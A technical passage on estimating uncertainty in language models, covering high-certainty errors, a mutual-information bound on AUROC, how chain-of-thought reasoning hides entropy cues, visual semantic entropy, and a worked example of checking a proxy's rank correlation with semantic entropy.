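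A model can also repeat an error even when it is able to give the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama, Mistral and Gemma models each question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. When they changed the text around these questions, the models answered 3% to 14% of them wrong, depending on the model, dataset and kind of prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

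Many of these errors came with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for each certainty score where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. For their instruction-tuned models, under natural-sounding prompts, 15% to 31% of the errors counted as certain when scored by semantic entropy. Across all models and three certainty scores, the share was 9% to 43%. Probes trained on labelled examples performed better on these errors than certainty-based methods did.

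Cox and colleagues pointed out that entropy depends on the wording of the prompt, so sampling over several wordings might expose some of these errors. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the score, the high-certainty errors under any two kinds of prompt overlapped by only 13% to 27% on average. That is more than chance would produce, but most of them did not recur as high-certainty errors when the prompt changed.

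### How little a score may say about correctness

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a general limit on such scores. Let C record whether an answer is right, let S be the score, and let $p_c$ be the share of right answers. The mutual information I(C, S) measures how much the score reveals about correctness, and it is zero if the two are independent. Then

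$$\left| \mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(C, S)}{2\, p_c (1 - p_c)}}$$

If half the answers are right and the score carries 0.01 nats of information, the AUROC can be at most 0.64. With 0.001 nats, it can be at most 0.54.

The bound holds because AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most the total variation distance between the scores of right and wrong answers, and Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the mutual information. The distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a score falls in any given set. The converse is false, because a highly informative score can still have an AUROC of 0.5. This can happen when the lowest and highest scores all belong to wrong answers and the middle ones to right answers.

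A second proof constructs a case in which token entropy carries almost no information. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is" and then chooses Canberra or Sydney with equal probability, and the rest of the sentence is predictable either way. The entropy at every token is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so no score computed from those entropies can distinguish the two cases.

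This proof concerns token entropy and shows only that such an output distribution is possible. A similar case is easy to construct for semantic entropy. A model that gives one fixed answer to every question, and is right half the time, always has a semantic entropy of zero.

In experiments with five models, Srey and colleagues trained a small network to turn each raw score into a probability that the answer is right. The table shows how this changed the AUROC in four cases, and the AUROC that reversing the raw score would have given.

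| Score | Model and dataset | Raw | Reversed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-C | Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| CoE-R | Ministral-3-8B, SciQ | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy | Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.747 |
| Semantic entropy | Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.694 |

The two Chain-of-Embedding scores were informative but had the wrong sign, as in earlier tests of the method. Checking the scores against a few labelled answers from the intended task would reveal the wrong sign.

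The semantic entropy results are harder to interpret. Neither the raw score nor its reverse comes close to the trained network's result, so the network must have treated middling values differently from extreme ones. That is odd for a score that should rise with uncertainty. Other researchers have also measured about 0.8 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. An error in computing the score therefore seems more likely than a failure of semantic entropy on ordinary trivia.

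### Reasoning before the answer

The way a model is prompted can hide signs of its uncertainty. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which usually makes the answer more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions. The first number in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

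| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Fall in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

After reasoning, the DeepSeek model assigned nearly as much probability to its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge as to its right ones. AUROC could also have fallen because reasoning changes which questions the model gets wrong. If reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect, the remaining errors will be harder to detect, even if no signal has disappeared.

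Some loss is to be expected from the way these scores work. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning R has largely settled it. For an answer A,

$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A, R)$$

The entropy at the answer token estimates only the first term on the right. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to one answer and half to another, and each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The entropy at the answer token is then 0.06 nats whichever chain the model follows, while the entropy over answers is 0.69 nats. A sampled measure captures this difference only if it samples new reasoning for each answer, rather than resampling the answer from one finished chain.

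Cheng and colleagues also tested eight detectors on open questions and news summaries, using three styles of reasoning prompt and four models. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), whereas about half would have fallen if the prompts had no effect. They conclude that methods comparing several samples held up better than those using internal states or self-evaluation.

The counts for individual detectors support this only in part. Out of 96 comparisons for each detector, AUROC fell in 48 for EigenScore, 56 for SelfCheckGPT-NLI and 64 for perplexity, but in only 41 for a score computed from attention in a single pass. Semantic entropy was not among the detectors, and the counts don't measure how far AUROC fell.

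One example shows why sampling can help. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model reasoned its way to a wrong answer and appealed to reliable sources, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Three of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore named the right film.

### Ambiguous images

With images, the samples themselves can be misleadingly uniform. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a picture of a bag that a model calls a "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is zero. When they altered the picture slightly, the answers became "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

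To find the cause, the researchers took ambiguous pictures for which Qwen2.5-VL had given a wrong answer. They applied the model's output matrix to the final hidden state of each part of the picture, computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities, and averaged it across the parts. A low average means the model's interpretation of the picture is largely fixed before it answers. Semantic entropy was high only for pictures with a high average. For the others, random sampling of tokens barely changed the answer, and semantic entropy rose only when the researchers altered the picture.

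This test used only wrong answers, so it can't rule out that altering the picture also makes right answers vary. But Ta and colleagues report that their complete method gave the most reliable estimates across five models and five datasets. The method alters only the picture, groups the answers by meaning, and averages the distances between groups, weighted by group size.

They advise against rewording the question while also altering the picture. When they combined reworded questions with altered pictures and grouped Qwen2.5-VL's answers by meaning, 54% of the answers in a typical group came from its most common wording and 39% from its most common picture. These percentages depend partly on the number of wordings and pictures, but they suggest that the wording influenced the answers more than the picture did. This may be why VL-Uncertainty, a method that changes both, did no better than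 semantic entropy in Seifi and colleagues' comparison.

For such pictures, developers need to repair the sampled measure before they train a proxy to reproduce it.

### Checking fidelity on the intended questions

Phillips and colleagues' advice to measure a student's fidelity on held-out questions applies to any proxy. The questions should be of the kind the system will receive, and they must not have been used to train the proxy or choose its layer. The prompt should be the one the system will use, including any request for reasoning. For each question, the user records the proxy's score, samples ten complete answers, and computes their semantic entropy.

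The table shows an invented example with four questions about famous people and four about obscure ones. Rank 1 is the lowest uncertainty, and questions with equal entropy share the average of their ranks.

| Question | Subject | Proxy | How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Proxy rank | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Famous | 0.21 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | Famous | 0.34 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
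| C | Famous | 0.18 | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| D | Famous | 0.27 | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| E | Obscure | 0.71 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 8 | 5 |
| F | Obscure | 0.58 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 5 | 6 |
| G | Obscure | 0.66 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | 7 | 7 |
| H | Obscure | 0.62 | 2, 2 and six single answers | 2.03 | 6 | 8 |

With ties, the rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

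$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{29}{\sqrt{42 \times 41.5}} \approx 0.69$$

The overall correlation looks respectable only because the proxy separates famous people from obscure ones. When each group is ranked separately, the correlation is −0.21 for the famous people and −0.40 for the obscure ones. If the system will mostly answer questions about famous people, the relevant figure is −0.21. A user should therefore repeat the calculation within any group that might explain the agreement, such as familiar subjects, yes-or-no questions or long prompts.

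Eight questions are far too few for a real decision. With 30 questions, a measured correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.79. Using 200 questions narrows the interval to about 0.50 to 0.68 but requires 2,000 sampled answers. Each group needs a similar number of questions for its own correlation to be informative.

Ties and sampling noise limit how closely a proxy can correlate with semantic entropy. If a share t of the questions tie at zero entropy, a proxy with no ties can reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1 - t^3}$. That is 0.97 when 40% of the questions tie and 0.81 when 70% do. Entropy estimated from ten samples is also noisy. A user can measure the noise by drawing a second set of ten answers and correlating the two sets of entropies. If that correlation is 0.80, even a proxy that tracked the underlying entropy perfectly would reach about $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89,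 against a single set.

A smaller number of graded answers can then test detection accuracy, and they also reveal how many errors the sampled measure misses.
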